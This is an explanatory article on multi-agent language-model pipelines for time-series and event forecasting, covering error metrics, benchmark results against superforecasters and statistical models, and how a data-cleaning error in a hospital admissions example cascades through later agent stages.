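# Multi-agent language-model pipelines for automated forecasting: number of agents, independent review and human approval

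## Forecasting pipelines, language-model agents and how forecasts are judged

A forecasting pipeline uses past data to predict future events or values in a fixed sequence of stages, each working from the output of the one before. Grid operators use such pipelines to schedule power stations, and hospitals use them to staff wards. In recent systems, language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do much of the work that analysts used to do. One examines and cleans the data, another chooses and tunes statistical models, and another combines their forecasts. Most of the terms used to judge how well these pipelines work predate language models.

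### From admissions records to a forecast

Suppose a hospital wants to forecast how many emergency patients it will admit on each of the next seven days so that it can plan the nursing rota. It has three years of daily counts. These counts form a series, which is a list of measurements in time order. The horizon is the future period the forecast covers, here seven days.

The analyst starts by plotting the admission counts, which are higher on Mondays and in winter. The counts are zero on nine days in one March because the records system failed. She can delete those days, fill them with typical values or leave them alone, but a model fitted to the zeros may forecast a slump every March.

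Then she tries some forecasting models. A forecasting model is a rule for predicting future values from past ones, usually with a few quantities that the analyst estimates from the data. The simplest rule repeats last week's values, so the forecast for next Monday is last Monday's value. This is a benchmark forecast, which more complex models have to beat. Exponential smoothing takes a weighted average of past values, with more weight on recent days. ARIMA, a classic model, predicts each day's value from the days just before it and from the model's own latest errors. Boosted trees, which are long sequences of small if-then rules, can also use data on school holidays and the weather.

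A flexible model can fit past data very well by reproducing its random variation, so the analyst compares candidate models on days she left out of the fitting. The data she uses to compare and choose models is called validation data. If she also wants an unbiased estimate of how well the chosen model will perform, she needs a holdout, which is a separate period, such as the latest three months, that she doesn't use to fit or choose models. She scores the chosen model on the holdout once, after making her choice.

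She cannot pick the validation days at random, because a model fitted to data from Tuesday and Thursday would have an unfair advantage in predicting Wednesday. The usual solution is rolling evaluation. She goes back to 1 January, fits each model to the data up to that date, forecasts the next seven days and records the errors. Then she moves to 8 January, refits with the extra week, and does it again. Twenty-six rounds give her 182 daily errors per model, all from forecasts the hospital could have issued at the time.

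If a model uses temperature, she has to give it the weather forecast of 1 January and leave out the later readings, which were not yet known. Leakage is information from the forecast period that reaches the model or its evaluation. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, separates feature leakage, such as the later temperature readings, from parametric leakage, where a language model's training text already contained the outcomes. Filtering the hospital's files by date does not remove parametric leakage, because the information is in the language model itself.

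Her two best models tend to be wrong on different days, so she averages their forecasts. The rota manager receives a forecast for each day, a plausible range around it and a note about the missing March data.

### Scoring a forecast

Suppose the hospital forecast 52 admissions for Monday and admitted 50 patients, then forecast 56 for Tuesday and admitted 70. The forecasts were off by 2 and 14. In the formulas below, $y_t$ is the actual value on day $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast and $n$ is the number of days.

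The mean absolute error (MAE) averages the misses and ignores their direction:

$$\mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left|y_t-\hat{y}_t\right|$$

Misses: 2 and 14 admissions.
MAE = (2 + 14) / 2 = 8 admissions.

The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each miss before averaging and takes the square root at the end, so that one large miss outweighs several small ones:

$$\mathrm{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(y_t-\hat{y}_t\right)^2}$$

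Squared misses: 4 and 196.
RMSE = √((4 + 196) / 2) = √100 = 10 admissions.

If the hospital's forecasts had been off by 8 patients on both days, the MAE and RMSE would both be 8. A ward that can handle eight unexpected patients but not fourteen should therefore track the RMSE.

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each miss by the actual value, which lets a manager compare a large hospital with a small one:

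$$\mathrm{MAPE}=\frac{100\%}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left|\frac{y_t-\hat{y}_t}{y_t}\right|$$

Percentage misses: 2/50 = 4% and 14/70 = 20%.
MAPE = (4% + 20%) / 2 = 12%.

MAPE has no value on a day with zero admissions, and it tilts the choice of model towards forecasts that run low.

Probabilities need a different measure. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

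$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(p_i-o_i\right)^2$$

Forecasts: 80% for an event that happened, 30% for one that did not.
Brier = (0.2² + 0.3²) / 2 = 0.065.

A lower Brier score is better. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, while a forecast of 100% for an event that never happens scores 1 on that question, the worst possible score. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe.

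### Numerical series and event questions

The same hospital might ask whether the regional health authority will declare an influenza emergency before 1 February. This is an event question, which needs a resolution criterion (what counts as a declaration) and a resolution date. The answer is a probability.

Xu and colleagues use one notation for forecasting time series and events. For a series known up to time $T$, with horizon $H$, the forecaster reports $\hat{p}(y_{T+1:T+H}\mid I_T)$, a distribution over the next $H$ values given the information $I_T$ available at that time. For an event, the forecaster reports $\hat{P}(Z=1\mid I_t)$, the probability that the event happens given the information available at time $t$, where $Z$ is 1 if it happens.

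In practice, numerical and event forecasting have little in common. With three years of admissions data, researchers can run dozens of rolling tests of the same model on the same quantity. The emergency declaration happens once or not at all, so a forecaster's skill can be measured only across many unrelated questions. Much of the useful evidence on events is also text, such as news reports and official announcements, which ARIMA cannot take as input. Researchers usually compare numerical forecasts with those of statistical models, and event forecasts with those of people and prediction markets, where traders bet on outcomes and the price serves as a probability.

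Forecasting a series and forecasting an event overlap. A question setter can turn a series into an event by asking whether unemployment will be higher next month than today, and a tournament can ask for a single figure, such as the number of cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. The two differ mainly in how much comparable history there is to test on.

### From automatic selection to agents

Automatic selection of forecasting models is an old idea. In 1970 the statisticians George Box and Gwilym Jenkins set out a procedure for choosing an ARIMA model that relied on an analyst to read the plots. In 2008 Rob Hyndman and Yeasmin Khandakar described software that automated the choice. Their auto.arima function searches many versions of the model and keeps the one that best balances fit and simplicity. Later packages fit collections of models and weight them by their validation error. These tools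 all need a reasonably clean series, and they search only the options that a programmer specified in advance.

A language-model agent can start at an earlier stage. Here, an agent is a language model with a role, instructions and tools, which acts in several steps and passes its output on. Xu and colleagues describe the steps as a loop: the model picks an action, a program carries it out, the result is added to the model's working record, and the model picks again until it issues a forecast. In the hospital's case, an agent might call a plotting tool, get back the nine zeros, decide to fill them, run ARIMA, read the error and try exponential smoothing. *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 47 papers, requires the language model to change the course of a multi-step workflow at least once, so a single prompt with a single answer does not count.

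When several agents share the job, an analysis agent diagnoses, cleans and describes the data, a selection agent picks, tunes and ranks candidate models, and a combination agent decides how to merge the chosen models' forecasts. TimeSeriesScientist, a system of four agents, divides the work in roughly this way.

A much simpler way to use a language model is to paste in the admissions counts as text and ask for the next seven numbers, so that the model generates the forecast itself. When an agent operates ARIMA instead, ARIMA computes the figures, and the language model influences them by choosing which days to repair, which candidates to try and which result to keep. Anyone can check those figures by rerunning ARIMA with the same settings, and can refit it as of any past date. A language model that generates its own forecast can't be refitted to 1 January in the same way, because its training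 data may run well past that day.

Accuracy gives little reason to have a language model produce time-series forecasts directly. Xu and colleagues find that current evidence does not establish that language models extrapolate numerical sequences better than specialised forecasting models do. They also cite an experiment in which researchers removed the language model from several forecasters built on one, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. Chen and colleagues see agents becoming competitive on recent public time-series leaderboards by using strong statistical and machine-learning models as tools. For questions about events, there is usually no suitable time-series model, such as ARIMA, for an agent to run, so the language model produces the probability itself after other parts of the pipeline have gathered the evidence.

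### How good AI forecasters are now

Most direct comparisons between AI and human forecasters use event questions. The best known is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the research group Epoch AI, it asks only about events whose outcomes are not yet known, so no system can have seen the answers in training. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for people with unusually good forecasting records. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead by a modest margin. The best language model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101.

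By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters, as it reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, is itself a pipeline. It generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves and filters recent material, collects forecasts from several models and has another language model examine their reasoning before giving the final answer. A test of whether this system and superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, which means that a difference at least as large as the one observed would often arise by chance if they were. This result doesn't show that they are equally accurate, and the institute claimed only that parity was likely.

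Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives later figures on ForecastBench's own index, where 100 is perfect foresight and 50 is the score for always forecasting 50%. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Someone who gave a probability of 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that did not would score 68.9, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.097.

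The objections to the parity finding are serious. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on different questions, and the institute corrects for this with a statistical adjustment that it admits grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues this point forcefully, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines the questions that ForecastBench takes from prediction markets and other forecasting platforms, where forecasters receive the current market price along with the question. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August, 442 did worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it after correction for multiple comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Parity on those questions may therefore partly reflect how well each side stays near the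 price it was given. The institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for fall 2026.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs contests in which people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, which avoids the problem of the 2024 baseline. Its Metaculus Cup is open to anyone. An AI from the company Preseen finished third in the spring 2026 Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot led the summer Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but still describes these as more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head matches. The fall Cup closes on 1 January 2027.

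The stricter test is Metaculus's FutureEval series, which compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). Their lead was 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

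AI forecasters seem to match the best human forecasters, within the tests' margin of error, on event questions that resolve within a few months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes a little further and writes that they equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. He puts general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised systems, which is a rough measure of what the surrounding pipeline adds. He also lists conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?) as a remaining challenge. A hospital deciding whether to open twenty more beds faces such a question.

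None of this work tests an agent on forecasting daily admissions. The closest tournament evidence is a set of 21 numeric questions from the spring. Bots outscored professionals by 3.47 points on these questions but trailed them on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warns against giving such small samples much weight. For a long time series, the benchmark is usually a statistical model, and Xu and colleagues still count ARIMA among the strong models that need little computation.

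## How the analysis, selection and combination agents work

*TimeSeriesScientist* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline of four agents that takes one numerical series from raw data to a written report. The Curator is the analysis agent, the Planner is the selection agent and the Forecaster is the combination agent. The Reporter then writes up their work. The agents always work in this order, and all four run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The system is worth studying closely because Zhao and colleagues published their formulas and prompts, and because two other research groups have since tested it.

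### Cleaning and describing the series

The Curator receives 512 consecutive values as text. GPT-4o reads them and returns a fixed set of fields: the mean, the standard deviation, the number of missing values and outliers, a quality score between 0 and 1, and a treatment for each kind of problem. The prompt tells GPT-4o to state the mean, although code could calculate it exactly.

GPT-4o chooses each treatment from a short list. For missing values, the options are to interpolate between neighbours, carry the last value forward or the next one back, fill in the mean, the median or zero, or delete the missing entries. For outliers, it chooses a rule for detecting them and a way to handle them, such as clipping them to a limit. Ordinary code then applies the treatments.

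One detection rule slides a window along the series and flags any value more than 1.5 interquartile ranges outside the middle half of the window's values. The interquartile range is the width of that middle half. For a strongly seasonal series, Zhao and colleagues suggest a window of one or two cycles. The hospital's admissions have a weekly cycle, so its window would be 7 or 14 days. Suppose the nine zeros from the records failure fell in a row. A 14-day window around them would contain nine zeros and five normal counts of about 50, so the middle half would run from 0 to about 50. The rule would flag only counts below −75 or above 125 and would miss all nine zeros. The code would have worked correctly, and only a different choice by GPT-4o, such as treating the zeros as missing, would have caught the failure.

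After the cleaning, GPT-4o chooses which plots to make, and code draws them. They usually include the series with its moving average; a split into trend, seasonal pattern and remainder; and an autocorrelation plot. The autocorrelation plot shows how closely each value resembles the values one, two or more steps earlier. GPT-4o then describes the trend, the seasonality and whether the series is stationary, meaning that its average and spread stay steady over time. The Planner receives this description, the plots and the cleaned data.

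The description can lack detail. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4o found signs of seasonality in a slice of hourly electricity use but wrote that the "exact periodicity is not immediately clear" and suggested looking at the seasonal plot. Hourly electricity use usually repeats every 24 hours, and several forecasting models need that period as a setting.

### Choosing and tuning the candidates

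The Planner chooses from a fixed library of 21 models. Seven are statistical methods such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing, six are forms of regression, four use decision trees and two are neural networks. The last two are Prophet, a forecasting tool originally from Facebook, and a Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. GPT-4o proposes models to suit the series, gives a reason for each, and lists values to try for two or three of each model's settings. The prompt's ARIMA example has three values for one setting, two for another and three for the last, which makes 18 combinations.

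Code does the rest. For each candidate model $m_i$, it samples a set $C_i$ of up to $N$ combinations of settings and keeps the combination $\theta_i^*$ with the lowest MAPE on the validation data:

$$\theta_i^*=\arg\min_{\theta\in C_i}\ \mathrm{MAPE}_{\mathrm{val}}\big(m_i(\theta)\big)$$

For each candidate model, the algorithm fits the model with every sampled combination of settings, forecasts the validation data each time, and records the best combination and its score. It then sorts the tuned models by validation MAPE and passes the best $k$ to the Forecaster, with their settings and scores.

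The search covers only the models GPT-4o shortlists, so if GPT-4o omits exponential smoothing, the pipeline cannot select it. The library includes a random walk, which repeats the last value, but this model need not be shortlisted, so the Planner can choose a model without comparing it with a benchmark forecast. The shortlist may also matter more than the ranking. The Planner's instructions call for three models, and the published example combines three, so the ranking there seems to have eliminated none. Ranking by MAPE also favors forecasts that are too low, which is a problem for a hospital planning its beds.

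### Combining the forecasts and reporting them

The Forecaster has three ways to turn the Planner's models into one forecast. It can use the best model alone, average the models' forecasts with more weight on the better models, or use a robust method such as the median, which a single extreme forecast cannot move far.

Zhao and colleagues give rules for this choice. If the second-best model's validation error exceeds the best model's by 5% or more, the system uses only the best model's forecast. If the gap is smaller, the system weights each model in inverse proportion to its error, then moves all the weights a tenth of the way towards equality. If the models disagree substantially, it uses the median or an average that drops the extremes.

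Validation MAPEs: 10%, 10.3% and 12%.
The runner-up trails by 3%, so the system averages.
Weights: 35.4%, 34.5% and 30.1%.

The result is close to a plain average. The default version of the rule can also divide by zero. It rescales MAE and MAPE so that the best candidate scores 0 and the worst scores 1 on each, then combines them. A model that leads on both measures therefore has a combined error of 0, which the 5% test divides by.

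It is unclear how closely the running system follows these rules. According to the main text, the Forecaster receives the validation scores, but the printed prompt includes only the candidates' forecasts and some plots, and asks GPT-4o to name a method and any weights. GPT-4o could not calculate error-based weights from these inputs. Either way, the system fixes the weights before it uses the test data, which prevents one kind of leakage.

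The Reporter then assembles the forecast with its confidence intervals, the test scores, the plots, a log of every decision and an explanation of why the other agents chose these models and weights. It does not rerun anything and cannot reject a forecast, so it does not serve as a review or approval step.

In the published example, on one slice of the electricity data, the system gave 40% of the weight to ARIMA, 35% to exponential smoothing and 25% to a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The combined forecast had a test MAPE of 11.20%, worse than exponential smoothing alone (10.73%) or ARIMA alone (11.09%). The Reporter listed all these figures in its report and recommended another look at the weighting, but the combined forecast remained unchanged. The test scores weren't available when the forecast was due, so one bad result doesn't prove that the decision was bad. However,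 Zhao and colleagues left basic facts about the example unreconciled. Their discussion lists Prophet instead of the random forest and describes no persistent trend, while the report describes a strong upward one.

Across the four stages, GPT-4o and ordinary code divide the work like this:

| Agent | GPT-4o decides | Code computes |
|---|---|---|
| Curator | Treatment of gaps and outliers, choice of plots, description of the series | Cleaned series, plots |
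| Planner | Shortlist of models, settings to try | Fitted models, validation errors, ranking |
| Forecaster | Combination method, possibly the weights | Individual and combined forecasts |
| Reporter | Wording of the explanation | Test scores, charts |

### How well TimeSeriesScientist forecasts

Zhao and colleagues tested the pipeline on 25 slices from each of eight public datasets. Four datasets come from electricity transformers, and the others cover weather, electricity use, exchange rates and influenza-like illness. Forecasts ran up to 720 steps ahead, or up to 60 weeks for influenza. On average, the pipeline's MAE was 10.4% lower than that of statistical methods and 38.2% lower than that of the best language model on each dataset, out of five asked to forecast directly.

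The language models were weak baselines. When prompted to continue the series, GPT-4o had a MAPE of 184% on one transformer dataset, 265% on another and 260% on electricity use, whereas a forecast of zero for every hour would have had a MAPE of 100%.

The 10.4% is more informative, though the comparison was still limited. It included three statistical baselines, and at short horizons simple linear models matched or slightly beat the pipeline. Zhao and colleagues did not test the pipeline against AutoGluon-TimeSeries, a package that automates model selection and combination. They also did not include pretrained time-series models, which are neural networks trained on large collections of series that can forecast a new one without any fitting. The slices are not all independent tests, because the influenza dataset has only 966 weekly values and its 25 slices of 512 must overlap heavily.

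Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the pipeline one at a time to see which mattered. MAE rose by an average of 41.8% without preprocessing, 36.2% without tuning and 28.3% without analysis, although removing analysis slightly improved two of the eight settings. All three steps therefore seem to help, but the experiment doesn't show whether they need a language model. A programmer can tune ARIMA with a simple loop, for example. A fairer test of GPT-4o's cleaning would have replaced it with a fixed rule, such as interpolating every gap, instead of removing it.

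The comparison also did not include a single agent with the same tools. The models that forecast directly had no library, validation data or tuning, so the 38% gap combines the effect of having tools with that of dividing the work among four agents.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the written reports in pairs. TimeSeriesScientist won more than 80% of its comparisons with each rival on soundness of analysis and on justification of the models, but only 54% on clarity against two of them. They do not say whether the judge was a person or another language model.

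### Other ways to divide the work

*TimeCopilot* (Garza and Rosillo, 2025) gives the whole job to one agent. The agent measures trend and seasonality, proposes candidate models, compares them by cross-validation (repeated tests on different stretches of past data) and selects one. It tries simple statistical models first and moves on to more complex ones only when needed. This order builds in a comparison with a benchmark forecast, a step the TimeSeriesScientist Planner can skip. The model library is also stronger, with pretrained models such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM.

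TimeCopilot's best-known result, however, provides little evidence about its agent, because no language model made any choices in producing it. Garza and Rosillo report the best overall performance on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of more than 144,000 series, for about $24 of computing. For every series, they took the median of three pretrained models' forecasts and adjusted the ranges so that their limits stayed in order.

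DCATS, from the payments company Visa, uses an agent to choose training data. *Empowering Time Series Forecasting with LLM-Agents* (Yeh, Lai and colleagues, 2025) applies it to traffic counts from 8,600 sensors in California. To forecast traffic at one sensor, GPT-4 Turbo is given facts about neighbouring sensors, such as the city, the freeway and how similar their traffic patterns are, and proposes five groups of sensors to use as training data. Code adapts a forecasting model to each group and measures the validation error. GPT-4 Turbo gets the results and proposes five more groups, and the process repeats until a round brings no improvement.

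Across 60 sensors and four forecasting models, DCATS cut error on later test data by about 6% on average, compared with training on all the sensors. The agent's reasoning may explain only part of this improvement, because DCATS also removes the most anomalous tenth of the data, and Yeh and colleagues did not compare DCATS with a simple rule such as using the five nearest sensors. The choice of forecasting model mattered more, since the best of the four had a lower MAE without DCATS than any of the other three had with it.

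*Nexus* (Das, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), from Google and Pennsylvania State University, lets the language model write forecast values but restricts their influence. An agent first studies the series alongside dated news and other records. It then produces a baseline forecast, called the anchor, by selecting a pretrained model or writing a forecasting program. Next, the language model makes two forecasts of its own, one by sketching the overall shape of the coming period before filling in the values, and the other by going step by step and concentrating on recent events. Nexus tests both methods on past periods, compares the forecasts with what happened and adds corrective instructions to the prompts.

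A formula then merges the three forecasts, with more weight on those that had smaller errors in the past. The full version also handles errors that persist from one day to the next. For a single day it reduces to

$$\hat{x}=\frac{a/(\tau_0\sigma_a^2)+q_1/\sigma_1^2+q_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/(\tau_0\sigma_a^2)+1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2}$$

where $a$ is the anchor, $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the language model's forecasts, and each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of that forecast's past errors. Das and colleagues set $\tau_0$ to 0.25, which gives the anchor four times the weight of an equally accurate rival.

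The anchor is 50 admissions, and the language model's two forecasts, which have equal past errors, are 56 and 62. With weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 respectively, the combined forecast is 33.3 + 9.3 + 10.3 = 53 admissions.

In TimeSeriesScientist, GPT-4o chooses the combination method, while in Nexus the language model does not influence the weights. The choice of weights made only a small difference, and most of the gain came from combining different forecasts. With equal weights and without the corrective instructions, Nexus's error was 4.4% higher on weather and at most 1.7% higher elsewhere.

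Das and colleagues also tested Nexus's explanations more carefully, by having two language models compare them blind with those of a directly prompted model. Each judge was given each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if the verdict was the same both times. With ties counted as half a win, Nexus scored 71% with one judge and 74% with the other. Das and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation can make a wrong forecast look credible.

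*FACTS-MAS* (Karthikeyan, Bid and Pan, 2026) forecasts the number of homes for sale in 15 US metropolitan areas with five agents, which cover recent history, economic conditions, the season, local characteristics and disasters. Each agent must issue its own forecast, and it gains weight by beating a forecast that repeats the last value. TimeSeriesScientist has no equivalent test. Its Planner scores the candidate models but does not require them to beat a benchmark forecast, and its Curator issues no forecast to score.

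Only the disaster agent used a language model, which rated how severely each event would affect the housing supply. Validation error rose with the weight given to these ratings, from 5.7% when they were ignored to 9.2% at the highest setting. Karthikeyan and colleagues therefore set the weight to zero, and they also retired the agent for local characteristics. On a holdout with hypotheses and tests fixed in advance, the combined forecast had a four-week MAPE of 1.2%, compared with 3.1% for repeating the last value. It was no more accurate than a single exponential smoothing model with a seasonal adjustment.

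In MAFS, "agents" are forecasters trained on different aspects of a series, such as coarse and fine time scales. They exchange information, and a lightweight voting step then merges their outputs. *Many Minds, One Goal*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, reports that MAFS beat single models on 11 benchmarks. Its description of MAFS doesn't mention a language model choosing tools or models, so the result is evidence about specialised forecasters more than about the agents in the other pipelines.

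### Tests against other agents and pretrained models

The first outside test was unfavourable to TimeSeriesScientist. *TemporalBench* (Weng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with general-purpose agent frameworks and a single GPT-4o prompt on retail, energy, clinical and physics data. When the task was to forecast from past values alone, the single prompt had the lower error on every dataset except physics, where TimeSeriesScientist did slightly better. On retail sales, TimeSeriesScientist had an MAE of 0.35 and a success rate of 43%, compared with 0.12 and 98% for the prompt. Weng and colleagues conclude that organising agents into a workflow does not guarantee better results and can add noise.

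This seems at odds with the 38% advantage that Zhao and colleagues found over direct prompting. Forecast length may partly explain the difference. In their tests, GPT-4o's direct forecasts for one transformer dataset had an MAE of 6.4 at 96 steps and 41.4 at 720, while the pipeline's error stayed around 2. A pipeline that calculates its forecasts with ARIMA helps most where a language model's own forecasts would drift.

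Weng and colleagues did not use ordinary forecasting models as their main baselines. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) did in *CastWorld*, which compares 24 methods on 1,310 forecasting tasks from 25 datasets. Their main measure is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which divides a forecast's MAE by the typical change from one seasonal cycle to the next in the training data. Lower scores are better, and repeating the last cycle would score roughly 1.

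| Method | Type | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX | Statistical model | 1.71 |
| TimeSeriesScientist | Agent pipeline | 1.42 |
| TimeCopilot | Single agent | 1.29 |
| TimesFM | Pretrained model | 1.26 |
| Chronos | Pretrained model | 0.99 |
| MoiraiAgent | Agent with a pretrained model | 0.90 |
| CastWorld's own agent | Agent with pretrained models and context | 0.83 |

TimeSeriesScientist beat ARIMAX, a version of ARIMA that accepts outside variables, which is consistent with the original claim that it outperforms statistical methods. But TimeSeriesScientist and TimeCopilot both lost to all four pretrained models in the comparison. One of these models, Chronos, uses only past values, as TimeSeriesScientist does, so its lead is hard to attribute to better information.

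The two agents in the table that beat Chronos could both call pretrained models. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), another benchmark, describes one such setup for MoiraiAgent. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol first calls Moirai-2, a pretrained model, for a complete forecast. It then has up to ten steps to inspect and edit that forecast with code, using a description of expected effects. CastWorld's winning agent has another advantage because its designers also built the benchmark and gave it weather records, events and background knowledge. For some tasks, the benchmark treats future conditions as perfectly forecast, but a hospital would not have perfect forecasts.

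Pan and colleagues also came close to running the missing test of one agent with the same tools. They gave a single language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the toolkits of seven systems in turn, with the same 250 tasks and the same limit on steps. On a forecast-quality scale from 0 to 100, the toolkits scored between 61.9 and 63.1, and TimeSeriesScientist's scored 62.1. Its tools were about as useful as the others in this setting, where four pretrained models were also available. The full pipeline's poor result probably has more to do with how it uses its tools, or with the models missing from its library.

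Agents can also make a forecast worse by revising it. On 48 shared tasks, GPT-6 Astra changed its first forecast in 19 cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 9. Most of these 28 changes helped, but in seven cases the agent submitted a revision that was worse than its first forecast.

Agents help most clearly when they have useful text to read. Das and colleagues tested Nexus on 245 series that came with a written description of a coming shock. Chronos-2, which could not use the description, had a normalised error of 0.193. A single agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro reduced the error to 0.068, and Nexus reduced it to 0.052, so most of the improvement did not require the three-stage design. The choice of language model mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 also had the description but scored 0.247, worse than Chronos-2. On data with dated event records, Nexus beat the best pretrained model by 26% on weather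 and 14% on electricity.

None of these tests includes AutoGluon-TimeSeries, so they do not show whether agents beat the best automatic forecasting software. The closest match to the hospital's problem is a set of monthly admissions series that Das and colleagues forecast without any text. Nexus had a MASE of 0.761 on these series, and TimesFM-2.5, which uses no agents and makes a single pass through the data, had 0.757.

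## How an error passes from one agent to the next

Each agent in a pipeline works from the previous agent's output, so a mistake in cleaning the data affects the choice of models, the combined forecast and the final report. The forecast can still be bad even if every later agent does its job correctly.

### An invented example

Suppose a hospital has five years of monthly counts of emergency admissions. For the first 56 months, the count stays around 1,000, mostly between 950 and 1,050. Then a neighbouring hospital closes its emergency department, and the count is 1,300 in each of the last four months. The data do not include the closure. These numbers are invented.

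The analysis agent picks TimeSeriesScientist's interquartile rule for outliers, with a window of 24 months, or two yearly cycles. The latest window has 20 ordinary months and four high ones at 1,300. The middle half of its values runs from about 985 to 1,035, so the rule flags all four high months, which are above the cutoff of 1,035 + 1.5 × 50 = 1,110. The agent has chosen to clip outliers, so code replaces each 1,300 with 1,050, near the top of the usual range.

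The selection agent tries three models: the average of the whole history, exponential smoothing with 30% of the weight on the latest month, and the last value. Each model forecasts one month ahead for each of the last 24 months. In ordinary months, the average misses by 25 admissions, smoothing by 27 and the last value by 35. The last value does worst because it carries each month's random variation into the next forecast.

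When scored on the cleaned data, the long-run average misses the 20 ordinary months by 25 admissions each, for a total of 500, and the four capped months by about 49 each, for a total of 195. Its mean absolute error is therefore 695 / 24, or about 29 admissions.

The same calculation for all three models, with cleaned and original data, gives these errors:

| Data given to the models | Data used for scoring | Long-run average | Exponential smoothing | Last value |
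|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 29 | 28 | 31 |
| Cleaned | Original | 71 | 69 | 73 |
| Original | Original | 70 | 54 | 42 |

The selection agent ranks the two models that stay closest to the old level above the last value because they have the lowest errors on the cleaned data. The last value is clearly the best on the original data.

The three models forecast 1,003, 1,038 and 1,050 patients for next month. The combination agent averages them and gets 1,030. Because the forecasts are close together and the models' past errors are small, it reports a narrow 90% range, from 970 to 1,090. If the neighbouring department stays closed, about 1,300 patients will arrive.

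Code fitted all the models to the same altered counts, so their agreement is not evidence that the forecast is right. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this kind of spreading error a cascading reliability failure and list it among six ways that groups of agents go wrong.

Clipping the four months would have been roughly correct if the records system had started counting some patients twice. Nobody can tell from the counts alone whether this happened, but someone could find out by phoning the neighbouring hospital.

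### What the later agents receive

TimeSeriesScientist could hide such an error in a similar way. In Zhao and colleagues' published algorithm, code tunes and scores the candidate models on the cleaned validation data, so a cleaning error also changes the values that forecasts are scored against. Their error formula leaves some doubt about this, because it uses the symbol for the original values. In the hospital example, scoring the same forecasts against the original counts would not have changed the ranking, but it would have raised the errors from about 30 to about 70, which would have been a clear warning.

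The prompts also discourage rechecking the data. After the cleaning, GPT-4o receives a prompt with the statement that "missing values and outliers have been handled" and an instruction to rate the quality of the cleaned data. The code also draws the plots from the cleaned series. The Planner's model-selection prompt then includes a written summary and a list of available models, but not the original values.

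The Forecaster's safeguard against disagreement wouldn't help either, because the models agree here and the median would be 1,038 anyway. One trace of the problem remains in the share of outliers, which the Curator records as 4 out of 60 months, or 6.7%. That figure doesn't show that the four months are consecutive and the most recent.

Asking a language model to inspect the series more carefully may not be enough. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TSQAgent*, degraded artificial series in known ways and showed pairs of them to six small or older models. The models correctly chose the better series on a given measure, such as noise, 54.7% to 61.0% of the time, while guessing would score 50%. When they listed the ways in which two series differed, more than half of their answers were wrong, and they included differences that weren't there. With programs that measured noise, gaps and trends,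 they were right 78% to 84% of the time on the first task. Larger current models may do better unaided, but a program can compare cleaned data with the original exactly.

### Which forecasting errors leave a trace

A capped rise is unusually hard to detect downstream because the cleaning removes the evidence. Other errors leave more behind.

| Error | Effect on validation scores | Where a check can still detect it |
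|---|---|---|
| Wrong units throughout the series | None on MAPE | Any stage that has a known figure to compare, such as the number of beds |
| Wrong seasonal period | Misses recur on the same days | Selection, by comparing with a seasonal benchmark forecast |
| Erased level shift | Scores stay good on cleaned data | Any stage that has the original series |
| Leakage | Scores are too good | Selection, by checking when each input became available |

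If someone enters daily admissions in the wrong units, every model can still fit the series well. The ranking by MAPE also stays the same, because percentage errors don't depend on scale. But a rota manager would notice a forecast of 5,200 patients on Monday, so this is one of the few errors that are easy to catch at the end.

If the analysis agent wrongly reports that daily admissions follow a 12-day cycle instead of a weekly one, the seasonal models will miss the Monday peak every week. A forecast that repeats last week's values may then be more accurate than all of them, which should prompt the selection agent to question the description it received.

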